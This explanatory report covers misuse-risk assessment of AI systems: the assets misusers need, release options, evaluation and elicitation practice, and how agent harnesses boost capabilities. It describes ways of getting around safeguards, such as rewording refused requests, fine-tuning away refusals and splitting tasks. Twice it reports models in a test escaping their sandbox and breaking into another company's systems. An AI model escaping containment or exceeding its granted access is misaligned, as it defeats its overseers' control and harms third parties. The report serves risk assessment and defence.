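# Which assets to assess when evaluating misuse risk from AI systems

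## What does someone need in order to misuse an AI system?

A misuse risk assessment estimates how likely people are to cause harm with an AI system on purpose, and how bad that harm would be. AI developers make these assessments before they release a new model, and government institutes and independent evaluators make them too. The harms range from fake intimate images of real people to cyberattacks and biological weapons. Draft guidelines in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) define risk as engineers usually do, by combining the probability of a harm with its magnitude. According to the guidelines, misuse risk depends on the model, the motives and resources of the people who misuse it, the applications that others build around it, and society's defences. People disagree about how far the other factors should draw attention away from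 the model itself.

Two people using the same language model may get different results, depending on their skill, money and tools. A novice with a chat window, a free evening and a few hundred dollars can type questions and read the answers, but has to judge alone whether they are any good. The novice may end up with a decent explanation of how a kind of attack works. A security professional can run the model inside an agent program, which lets it issue commands on a computer, read the results and try again. The professional can also pay for thousands of attempts and tell which failures are promising, and so may end up with a working attack.

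A threat actor is a person or group who might misuse an AI system, described by skill, money, time and other resources. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) sorts threat actors into tiers, with budgets from under $1,000 to over $10 million and time horizons from less than a day to more than six months. Developers are rarely this specific. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve developers and found that some describe actors only as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", while others don't describe them at all. One exception was the company Magic, whose 2024 policy described a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to work and $1 million of computing power.

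The difference between a model and a system partly explains what separates the novice from the professional. A model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A system combines one or more models with other components to make something people can use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Web access makes the system more capable than the model alone, while a content filter makes it less useful to a criminal. Testing the model can therefore give different results from testing the system.

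### The six assets

An asset is anything a misuser needs in order to cause harm with AI. There are six kinds, and the model's developer controls only some of them.

1. *Model weights* are the numbers a model learns in training. On suitable hardware they are enough to run the model and to modify it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by Bengio and colleagues' account, so almost every misuser depends on weights that somebody else produced. The developer controls them until it publishes them or a thief takes them.
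2. *Scaffolding and tools.* Scaffolding means the prompts and code around a model that make it plan, remember, retry and work through many steps. The tool harness is the part of the scaffolding that gives the model tools, such as a command line or browser, and carries out its actions. A developer controls the scaffolding in its own products. It has little say over what outsiders write once they can send requests to the model from their own programs.
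3. *Computing power.* Developers need it to train a model, and users need it every time they run one. The computing power spent on running a model is inference compute, which people often count in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A company that runs the model as a service can ration it. Someone who has downloaded the weights rents or buys hardware elsewhere.
4. *Expertise* covers skill with AI models and knowledge of the harmful field. Zhang keeps the two apart, sensibly, since a person may know how to retrain a model and know no biology. The developer controls neither, though its model may stand in for some of both.
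5. *Physical and operational infrastructure* includes laboratories, equipment, restricted materials and, for a cyber operation, the machines and privileged accounts from which to run it. Ownership matters as well as access: a university can shut a student out of its laboratory, and nobody can do that to a group with a laboratory of its own. Suppliers, host institutions and regulators have some control here. AI developers have almost none.
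6. *Access to a target* means a way to reach whatever the misuser wants to harm or influence: a network, a physical place, an audience for propaganda. Control lies with the target's owners and defenders.

Money and time are not on the list because they help an actor through the other assets. Money buys computing power, equipment and other people's skill, and time lets an actor learn and retry.

The boundaries are also less firm than a numbered list makes them look, because a capable model can sometimes obtain an asset that its user lacks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recounts an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into the systems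 of another company, Hugging Face, which they had not been given access to. It is much harder for a model to make up for a missing asset in biology, because it can help design an experiment but cannot supply the materials.

CSIS describes an actor's resources as rungs on a ladder leading to a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that actor. A state or a trained expert starts with many rungs, a novice with few, and AI adds some of the missing ones. The rungs still missing matter as much as the ones AI adds. The U.S. AI Safety Institute similarly says that existing controls on dual-use materials, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, may affect the real-world risk more than the model does.

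### What a developer guards and what a misuser holds

"Asset" also has an older meaning, more common in security work, of something valuable that its owner must protect. A company's list of assets in this sense will include customer records and source code, which a would-be poisoner has no use for, and will leave out the poisoner's laboratory. A list made for one purpose therefore works poorly for the other. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that risk managers are supposed to begin by deciding which assets, processes and activities an assessment covers, but that there is no standard way to list the dependencies of AI systems built from many suppliers' parts.

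Model weights are assets in both senses, because the developer has to guard them and anyone who holds them can run the model without the developer's oversight. Bengio and colleagues compare stolen weights to published ones, but a thief may get the most capable models and avoid any mitigations that accompany an open release. They knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers, so the lack of confirmed thefts may be partly because those attackers had not tried.

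The U.S. AI Safety Institute distinguishes *unauthorised access* from *unauthorised use*. The first means obtaining, without permission, a model's weights or other information that substantially helps someone recreate the model. The second means abusing access that the developer granted, for instance by tricking a chatbot into answering a request it should refuse. Better data centre security does not prevent this second kind of misuse.

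Protecting a model's weights does not fully protect its capabilities, because someone can reproduce part of them through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, and that distillation can spread advanced capabilities even from models whose weights stay private.

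### Capability, uplift and risk

A capability is something a model can do, and how well it can do it under given conditions. CSIS defines a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. Risk also includes how probable and how severe the harm is. Older industries state their limits in terms of risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly set capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. These are easier to test, but they are a proxy for risk. They capture the possibility of harm but tend to leave out who might misuse the model and what other resources those people have.

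Uplift and marginal risk both connect capability to risk, and they are easy to confuse. *Uplift* is how much access to an AI system improves a person's performance on a harmful task or a proxy task (a safe stand-in that calls for similar skills). *Marginal risk* is the additional risk from a model or a release, compared with what people could already do without it.

Suppose that 10 in 100 novices can complete a laboratory-planning exercise with a search engine, 30 in 100 with a model that is already free to download, and 33 in 100 with a new model. The new model's uplift is 23 percentage points over the search engine but only 3 points over the free model. The 3-point uplift is the relevant figure for the marginal risk of releasing the new model, because novices already have access to the free one. To estimate that risk, an assessor also needs to know how many people would attempt misuse,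 whether they could get the materials, and what would happen if they succeeded.

How much risk a model appears to add depends on the baseline, and developers do not agree on one. Ziosi and colleagues found comparisons with human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. If each company compares its model with the latest rival, every release can look harmless while the total risk keeps rising. In the invented example, ten releases that each add 3 points would double the novices' success rate from 30 in 100 to 60.

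### From internal use to downloadable weights

How a developer releases a model determines which assets come with it and which a misuser has to find elsewhere. The release options below follow the range that Bengio and colleagues set out. An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Fine-tuning is further training on new data to change how the model behaves.

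| Release option | What outsiders can do | What this means for a misuser |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; only the developer uses the model | Has to be an insider or a thief |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application, such as a chatbot | Gets the developer's scaffolding and computing power, under the developer's eye |
| API access | Send requests from their own programs | Can add scaffolding and tools |
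| API access with fine-tuning | Also train a version of the model on their own data | Can also try to weaken its refusals |
| Open-weight | Download, run and modify the model | Needs hardware; can remove safeguards in private |
| Weights, data and code, with licence limits | Also study and reuse the training code and data | Faces a licence, which binds only those who respect it |
| Fully open | The same, without restrictions on use | Faces no limits from the developer |

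The biggest difference in access is between fine-tuning a model through an API and downloading its weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and others can use the model only through a service. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. With a closed model, the developer can update its filters, watch for abuse, cut off an account or shut down the service. Once the weights are public, none of these measures work on the downloaded copies, and no one can recall them.

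This matters most for safeguards, the measures that stop harmful use, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks. Safeguards make assets harder to misuse but are not assets themselves. On a closed service they can be brittle, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that models trained to decline harmful requests often comply when someone rewords the request. On an open-weight model, a skilled user can remove the refusals by fine-tuning and run the model without the filters. Keeping a model closed does not solve the problem for long, since Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

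### How evaluators test

Evaluators rely on three kinds of test.

*Automated tasks* are questions or computer exercises that software can score without a human. In cybersecurity, the standard exercise is the capture-the-flag task, a hacking problem in which the model shows it has succeeded by finding a hidden piece of text. A cyber range, which is a simulated computer network, is more demanding and lets evaluators safely test multi-step attacks.

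In *expert red-teaming*, specialists act as adversaries. They try to bypass the safeguards or get help that would matter to a real attacker, then assess the results.

*Human trials*, or uplift studies, compare people who can use the model with similar people who can't, usually on a proxy task. They measure what a person and a model achieve together, and their results depend heavily on whom the researchers recruit and how much time the participants get.

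The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests starting with cheap automated tests, which may indicate that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and moving to more expensive ones when the results are worrying or unclear. This approach relies heavily on low scores. David Krueger, a machine learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. One reason is that results depend on elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, scaffolding, tools or further training. A model may fail because it cannot do the task, or because the evaluator gave it a poor tool harness and too few tries. The Institute therefore asks evaluators to account for any gap between their own effort and what a threat actor could manage. Zhang points out that the number of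 attempts is also an assumption about the actor, since allowing 100 tries to get one success assumes someone with more money and patience than allowing 5.

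## Is the model the right thing to assess?

Most misuse assessments start with a model and what someone could do with it. Under official guidance and the developers' own policies, assessors should also consider tools, computing power, release plans and likely misusers. People still disagree about how much beyond the model an assessment should cover, and whether a company can sensibly assess things it doesn't own.

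### What the current guidance covers

The most detailed American guidance on misuse risk is a draft from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), numbered NIST AI 800-1. The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses the companies that first develop a model. The Institute wants these developers to write threat profiles before training begins. Each profile identifies someone who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that person would have to complete, how much the model's abilities matter to each task, and the resulting harm. One capability may need several profiles because, for instance, a criminal group and a state would use automated discovery of software flaws differently.

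Assessing the chain of tasks means looking beyond the model, because a model often helps with only some of the tasks. The others may require physical infrastructure or a way to distribute something. The Institute asks developers to consider what tools the actor already has, how hard the materials are to get, how many such actors there may be and how well society could defend itself. Since the model doesn't exist yet, the developer forecasts its abilities from "proxy models", similar models already in use. The developer can later compare the forecast with what happened.

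Developers then test the model during training, after training and again once it is part of a product. For red-teaming, the Institute suggests considering every level of access an attacker might have, from a limited API to the weights, and finding the lowest level at which the red team succeeds. If the team has less time or expertise than a real attacker, the developer can compensate by giving it more access to the model or by splitting a hard task into pieces. Any proxy task should be at least as easy as causing the real harm, because otherwise the team might fail at the proxy even though an attacker could cause the harm.

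The Institute released the second draft of its misuse-risk guidelines on 15 January 2025. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts commented on the first draft, and the second added long appendices on cyber misuse and on chemical and biological misuse. The second draft cites an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked five days after its release. Comments closed in March 2025, and the January draft is still the latest known version.

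The Institute has since changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST gives it the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for "demonstrable risks", such as those from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Its newer drafts cover particular kinds of measurement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) introduces a draft on tests that software can score, and notes that such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another in November, on uplift, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. In August 2026, the White House finalised its own voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, *US finalises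 voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). The US government has thus produced more guidance on measuring capabilities, while its broadest document on misuse risk has stayed a draft.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has more legal weight. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

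An appendix to that chapter sorts the sources of risk into three groups. The first two are the model's capabilities and its propensities, meaning tendencies such as deceiving users. The third is affordances, meaning the ways of acting that a model's surroundings give it, and other outside factors. It includes access to tools, computing power and physical systems, the developer's release and distribution strategy, and how easily someone could steal the model or strip out its guardrails. It also includes the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors. Together, these entries touch on nearly all the assets a misuser needs.

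The Code also requires signatories, at a minimum, to match both the elicitation that realistic misusers could achieve and the way signatories expect people to use the model. These can be quite different tests. Customers of a coding model may use it inside a programming product with its refusals intact, while a criminal may remove the refusals and connect the model to hacking tools. Testing only the product would miss what the model can do in the criminal's setup.

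The large developers make similar commitments in their own safety policies: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*. Companies revise these documents often. The table summarises the elicitation clauses in versions from 2025.

| Developer | What evaluators add to the model | Whose efforts they try to match |
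|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that rarely refuses; fine-tuning if the weights will be public | Threat actors at the high end of what OpenAI expects |
| Anthropic | Scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting, on a version without safety training that could hide its abilities | A realistic attacker, who may have stolen the model or bypassed its safeguards |
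| Google DeepMind | Appropriate scaffolding and other additions | People likely to build systems with the model, malicious or not |
| Microsoft | Fine-tuning, better prompts, several copies working together and whichever tools help most | The actors in the threat model for each capability |
| Meta | Tools and scaffolding that already exist | A particular threat actor who might use them |

Of the five clauses, Google DeepMind's is the vaguest about misusers. OpenAI's is the most explicit about release, since it calls for fine-tuning when outsiders will be able to fine-tune the weights. Microsoft and Anthropic accept that their evaluators may have fewer resources than an attacker and plan to extrapolate from what their own staff achieve, but neither clause specifies how. Meta calls the version of the model it prepares for testing "the asset", which gives the word another meaning.

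These clauses matter because test results can determine whether a company applies safeguards. Zhang describes most company policies as sets of if-then commitments, in which a model that crosses a capability threshold triggers safeguards that the company chose in advance. Suppose a company sets its threshold at solving half of a set of hacking tasks, and its model solves 30% with a basic tool harness and 60% with a good one. The safeguards then apply only if the company tests with the good harness, although the model is the same.

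Elicitation also cannot cover every asset, however much effort evaluators make. They can give a model a browser or pay for more inference compute, but they cannot provide a laboratory or a disgruntled employee inside a target company. The assessment covers those assets only if the developer included them in its threat profiles.

### Why start with the model?

The simplest reason to assess the model is that every misuse of AI needs one, and only a few developers make the strongest ones. Thousands of people write scaffolding and tools, often without telling anyone, so an assessor would have to find those tools before testing them, whereas a model's developer knows what it is about to release. The U.S. AI Safety Institute addresses developers for similar reasons: they know most about how the model works, they decide how others first get access to it, and changes they make early can reduce risk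 in every application later built on it.

Developers can also assess a model before release, while they can still act on the results. Zhang cites Mythos, which Anthropic did not release to the public because of cybersecurity concerns. Assessing the tools criminals built with it would have come too late to inform that decision. Early testing matters even more when a developer plans to publish the weights, because the developer cannot take them back.

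An asset can be necessary for an attack without deciding whether the attack succeeds, so the first of these arguments is weaker than it seems. Every AI-assisted cyberattack also needs electricity, for example, but nobody suggests assessing the power supply. A better argument for assessing the model is that it changes so quickly. The number of people with laboratory training changes little from month to month, whereas a new model can give all of them a new ability on the same day. An assessor with limited time has good reason to look first at whatever has changed since the last assessment.

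The strongest general-purpose models come from a handful of companies, but other developers can matter too, because a smaller, specialised model may be more useful for a particular harm. AI 800-1 covers "dual-use foundation models", which the executive order defined as having at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights, and as posing a serious risk at certain tasks. In their comments on the first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models that met the size and training criteria. They thought few of these, if any, posed serious risks at the time.

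The same definition may exclude biological design tools, which are AI models specialised for work such as designing proteins. Schuett and colleagues wanted NIST to say that parts of the guidance might also apply to these tools. In its second draft, the Institute acknowledges that many smaller, specialised models can be misused but leaves them outside the guidance's scope. A rule based on model size can therefore miss small models that are dangerous, as well as include large ones that are harmless.

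### Does safety belong to the model at all?

The best-known argument against focusing on models comes from *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how someone will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment.

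A phishing email may look exactly like an ordinary work email. It might remind an employee about a deadline and ask them to open a document or click a link. The harmful part is in the document or behind the link, and the model that writes the email has access to neither. A developer that wanted its model to refuse every such request would have to stop it writing ordinary work emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in places such as email filters and web browsers, which can inspect the link.

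Someone who wants help with a harmful project can hide its purpose from the model or divide it into innocent-looking requests, and better training won't give the model facts that the user has withheld. This is a serious problem for any assessment that counts a refusal as evidence of safety. For example, a model may refuse to "write a phishing email" but write the same email for someone who calls it a reminder.

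Some harms depend much less on context. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever the user says they are for, and a developer can test whether a model produces them. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked AISI to separate predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those from chatbots. The division is sensible, but the examples are less convincing. The risk from a model that designs molecules also depends on context, because somebody has to make the molecule.

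AI agents complicate the phishing argument further, because a model that does more of the work usually has more of the context. In 2024, people mostly used language models to produce text and did everything else themselves. An agent that carries out most of an intrusion has access to the target's network and the stolen passwords, so it has far more information to help it recognise what is going on. The user can still lie to the agent by claiming that the target's owner has authorised a security test, or split the work between several agents that each see only a small part of it.

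Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also leaves more room for testing models than its title suggests. Its case against relying on a model's refusals is strong, but its case against measuring a model's capabilities is much weaker. They recommend using red-teaming to give defenders early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, and having it led by outsiders who don't share the developer's incentives. Giving that warning requires assessing what a model can do. Evaluators can test whether a model can find flaws in widely used software when given a command line, even if "safe" may not describe a model on its own.

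Lee Sharkey and colleagues offer a way to state such claims more exactly in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2024), written at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They separate what a system could do in principle from what its surroundings let it do, and they define three sets of capabilities:

- *Absolute capabilities* are everything the system could do if it had whatever affordances it might need.
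- *Contextual capabilities* are what it can do now, with the affordances it has.
- *Reachable capabilities* are its contextual capabilities plus those it could gain by obtaining further affordances for itself.

Suppose a model can write working attack code but runs in a chat window without internet access. Breaking into a server is one of its absolute capabilities, but in that setting it can only produce text. If the model has a command line and a network connection, breaking in becomes a contextual capability. If it has a browser and a payment account instead, it might be able to rent a server and run the code from there, which makes breaking in reachable.

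The third set matters because a model's surroundings don't always contain it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An assessor who had looked only at the tools OpenAI intended to provide would have underestimated what the models could do. Testers choose a model's starting affordances, but a capable model may be able to add to them.

The framework needs one adjustment for misuse. Sharkey and colleagues write about the affordances of an AI system, but a misuse assessment is about a person and a system working together, and the person can supply affordances the system lacks. A user who copies code from a chat window into a terminal, runs it and pastes back the error message does the job of a tool harness, but more slowly. Removing tools from a product therefore limits a patient, skilled user less than it limits a novice, who may not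 know where to paste the code.

Absolute capabilities are also impossible to measure directly, since nobody can try every tool and every amount of computing power. Any test measures contextual capabilities in a particular setting. Even a plain list of questions comes with instructions, a word limit and a number of attempts. No one has therefore ever assessed "the model alone", and evaluators have to infer how it would perform in other settings. Under the EU Code and the company policies, evaluators test the model in a generous setting and treat the result as an approximation of its full ability, which is reasonable as long as they report the setting.

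### Can a developer foresee other people's tools?

If capability depends on tools, a developer needs to know which tools people will use, including those that don't exist at release. A developer who releases a good coding model can expect people to give it a command line and let it run for hours, but will find it much harder to predict that someone will connect it to a particular company's billing software, or to five other models that check each other's work. The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists this unpredictability among the main difficulties of managing misuse risk, since people build general-purpose models into systems that the developer never considered.

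The Center for Data Innovation pointed out that misuse can spread from one AI agent to the next when agents work in groups. A developer can test how its own agent responds to a malicious instruction from another agent, but it cannot test every combination in which customers might place that agent, and many of the other agents will belong to competitors.

The EU Code deals with this problem partly by limiting what developers must foresee. Signatories agree that an assessment should include, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, they must also leave a safety margin for later improvements in capability. A margin is useful because developers don't have to predict which tools will appear. To decide how large it should be, though, they still need some idea of how much tools tend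 to improve results.

Anthropic's 2025 policy instead set a time limit, calling for a new comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The company used calendar time because it had no better measure of how much the improvements added. Six months is arbitrary, as the company more or less admitted, but regular retesting covers tools that nobody predicted. But a better harness may appear the week after a test, and users then have a stronger, untested system until the next one.

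How well retesting works depends on how the model is released. With a closed model, the developer can repeat its tests using the latest public tools and tighten access if the results are worse. With an open-weight model, the developer has to predict how people will use the weights for as long as they remain useful. Others can still test the model later. According to NIST, for example, the American centre that is now CAISSI has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Such an assessment can help defenders prepare, but it cannot undo the release.

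Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, especially for systems whose abilities depend on prompts, tools and connections to other software, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. They class this as a shortcoming in implementation, meaning that people broadly agree on what to do but don't do it well. That seems right for the more obvious tools, since a developer doesn't need to predict the future to test its model with a popular public harness.

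A developer can reasonably foresee kinds of tools, test the best current example of each, and leave a margin for later ones, but it cannot foresee every product, and a claim to have done so would be hard to believe. The companies and individuals who build the unforeseen tools are better placed to test them, but they need a reason to do it.

### Who is responsible for the other assets?

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's second draft divides some of this work among eight groups besides the original developers. It suggests that platforms hosting models should set terms of service and watch for misuse. Companies that adapt a model or build it into an application should start from the developer's information and manage the risks their own changes create. Outside evaluators, academics, app stores, government agencies and members of the public have smaller roles.

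But the list has gaps. It includes cloud companies as suppliers to those who develop and deploy models, and the advice to them is about protecting model weights. It doesn't cover customers who rent processors to run a downloaded model for a crime. Laboratory suppliers are not among the eight groups, although the Institute thinks controls on physical materials may matter more than the model does.

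GovAI and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties organisation, had both pressed for attention to these other parties. In GovAI's comments on the first draft, Schuett and colleagues argued that developers should take extra steps to manage the risks from whatever others build on their models, and that the people building on them should consider following the guidelines where appropriate. They also said developers might benefit from choosing responsible providers of computing power. CDT welcomed the second draft's recommendations for actors other than developers, and wanted platforms such as Hugging Face to set norms for documenting how developers manage misuse risk.

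Even with these recommendations, it can be unclear who should assess the finished system. For example, one company might publish a model that a second company fine-tunes to find software flaws. A hosting platform distributes the modified version. A small security firm downloads it, adds a tool harness, runs it on rented processors and sells the result as a network testing service. The first company finished its assessment before any of this happened. The second tested its version without the harness, and the security firm mainly checked that its product worked. Each may have done its own part competently, but nobody has assessed what a criminal with a stolen customer account could do with the whole service.

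Ziosi and colleagues list the choice of what to assess as an open problem. International standards expect an organisation to identify its role, for instance as a producer, provider or customer of AI, and to set the boundary of its assessment to match. But companies such as Microsoft and Google are both producers and providers, and a customer who fine-tunes a model starts to look like a producer. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that when a system combines parts from many suppliers, problems can go unnoticed where the parts meet, and accountability can weaken further down the supply chain.

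Ziosi and colleagues also class the boundary problem, unlike the failure to anticipate misuse, as a conflict with traditional risk management. This suggests that more diligence alone won't solve it. Older methods work best when one organisation can describe a product, its purpose and its limits, and no single organisation can do that for a model that thousands of companies modify for their own purposes. They leave the solution to regulators, standards bodies, supply-chain experts and developers at both ends of the chain.

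Assessors can avoid part of the difficulty by separating the duty to consider an asset from the duty to control it. A model's developer cannot inspect every university laboratory, but it can find out roughly how many people have access to suitable ones and use that figure in its risk estimate. The U.S. AI Safety Institute takes this approach when it asks developers to account for limits on physical resources and to update their estimates if society becomes more or less vulnerable. The people who run a laboratory remain responsible for securing it.

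Widening the assessment beyond the model can give a developer an excuse to release a risky one. The developer can argue that misusers lack materials, skills or targets, and it suffers little of the harm if those barriers turn out to be weaker than it claimed. Outsiders also find such a claim harder to check than a test score. A developer that relies on somebody else's barrier to justify a release should therefore produce evidence that the barrier works and say what would change its mind.

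Independent experts could provide some of that evidence. CDT asked the Institute to encourage developers to consult them when writing threat profiles and designing evaluations, and to include them in red teams, because employees have a stake in the outcome. It also argued that a threat profile needs information about the social environment as much as technical information about the model. To assess the risk of fake intimate images, for example, a developer needs to know how people usually make and spread them, and a social scientist is more likely to know this than a machine learning engineer. CDT's third concern was privacy. Monitoring users may reveal their tools and targets, but CDT did not think this justified reading everyone's conversations, and it recommended techniques that show the developer only anonymous, aggregated information.

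Schuett and colleagues proposed a different way to divide assessment between the model and its deployment. They wanted NIST to let developers base deployment decisions on capability thresholds, which focus on the model, instead of comparing risk estimates with a fixed limit. They also wanted developers of the most capable models to prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a specific deployment context. To make that argument, a developer must describe the model's surroundings and defend any assumptions about them. A safety case written for a chatbot with monitoring would not cover the same model offered as a free download, because the monitoring would be gone.

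Ziosi and colleagues also mention a proposal for an AI bill of materials, which lists a system's components and where they came from. In the example of the network testing service, it would show the security firm that its product contained a model fine-tuned to find software flaws, and it would give an assessor a starting point. Even a complete list would include only what the firm had assembled, so the assessor would still need a threat profile to cover the criminal's own tools, skills and access to a target.

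## How much do scaffolding and tools add to a model's dangerous abilities?

The small security firm in the last example turned a downloaded model into a network testing service by adding a tool harness. Measured gains from adding a harness range from almost nothing to more than tripling a model's score. The results vary so much partly because harnesses tend to matter more on long jobs, and because some studies compare a good harness with a poor one while others compare several good ones.

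### How an agent program works

A language model takes in text and produces text. It can write a command for a computer, but something else has to run it. An agent program does this in a loop:

1. The program sends the model a goal, a list of available tools and any results so far.
2. The model replies with its next action, such as a command to list the files in a folder.
3. The program runs the command and captures the output, including any error message.
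4. The program adds the output to the record and sends the record back to the model, which chooses another action.

The loop ends when the model reports that the job is finished or when the time or money runs out. Looping helps because the model can correct its mistakes. If it mistypes a command, it gets the error message and can try again, whereas in a chat window the mistyped command would simply be a wrong answer. A basic loop takes very little code. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, the programming harness mini-SWE-agent has roughly 100 lines.

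The harness also has to provide memory, because a model retains nothing from one request to the next. On a long job, the record of its work eventually becomes longer than the model can take in at once. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) describes a harness called ARTEMIS, built partly to solve this problem. ARTEMIS keeps notes and a task list, and divides a job into sessions. At the end of a session, it summarises the progress, clears the record and resumes from the summary.

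Some harnesses give the model only a command line, while others add a browser, a file editor or specialised security programs. More tools don't always help. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) includes a case where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

Models sometimes report success when they have failed, so a good harness checks their results. In ARTEMIS, a separate module tries to reproduce each reported vulnerability and throws out duplicates and false alarms. Checking also helps in ordinary programming. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a study of coding agents, running tests after the last change to the code roughly doubled the odds of success for all three models.

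A harness can also divide the work among several agents. In ARTEMIS, one model supervises and assigns tasks to sub-agents, each with instructions written for its task. On average, about three sub-agents worked at once, and the most was eight. Each sub-agent needs only the record of its own task, so the record stays short.

The agents can also run in different harnesses. The security firm Alias Robotics tested this in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026), using the same model in every harness. The best single harness solved 15 of 33 capture-the-flag tasks. Four harnesses working separately solved 17 between them, and a group of harnesses that shared their findings solved 19, so about half of the improvement came from more varied attempts and the rest from sharing.

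### Separating the harness from the model

To find out what a harness contributes, researchers hold the model fixed and vary the harness. They then hold the harness fixed, vary the model and compare the two effects. Suppose that two models attempt the same hacking tasks in two harnesses, with these invented success rates:

| | Basic harness | Better harness |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 20% | 50% |
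| Stronger model | 40% | 60% |

The better harness adds 30 points for the weaker model and 20 for the stronger one. Switching to the stronger model adds 20 points with the basic harness and 10 with the better one. In this example, the harness therefore matters more than the choice of model. The harness's effect also depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, gives a way to reduce such a table to one number. It measures variation by adding up squared differences from the average score, and it divides this variation into four parts: the model, the harness, their interaction and differences between repeated runs. The *harness share* is then:

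harness share = (harness + interaction) ÷ total variation

In the invented example, which has no repeated runs, the harness share is about 74%. This figure applies only to the models and harnesses in the table. If the two models had been almost identical, the share would have been close to 100%, even if a much better model was available elsewhere.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Percentage points are hard to compare across tests, since 10 extra points may be easy to get on one test and very hard on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. It expresses an improvement as the amount of extra training that would have had the same effect. The calculation has three steps:

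1. Train a model with an amount of computing power C and measure its performance.
2. Add the enhancement, such as a browser or an agent program, and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate C′, the computing power needed to train a model that performs equally well without the enhancement.

A tool's compute-equivalent gain is C′ ÷ C, where C is the computing power used to train the model and C′ is the computing power needed to train a model that does as well without the tool. If a model with a browser does as well on a test as a model without one that was trained with five times the computing power, the browser has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on that test.

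One of Davidson and colleagues' examples was Toolformer, a small language model that researchers had trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3's training had taken about 20 times as much computing power, so the gain was more than 20. Most of the enhancements they reviewed had gains above 5, and some were above 20. Adding them typically took less than 1% of the computing power used for the original training, but they could greatly increase the computing power needed to run the model. An agent program called LATS, for example, had a gain of more than 10 on a programming test but took about 80 times as much computing power to run as the plain model.

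Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's experiments, so many of the gains are minimums, and they did not have high confidence in any single estimate. Each gain also applies only to a particular test. For example, training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction-following but none on many other language tasks. Many of the enhancements they counted, such as better training data, are not scaffolding or tools.

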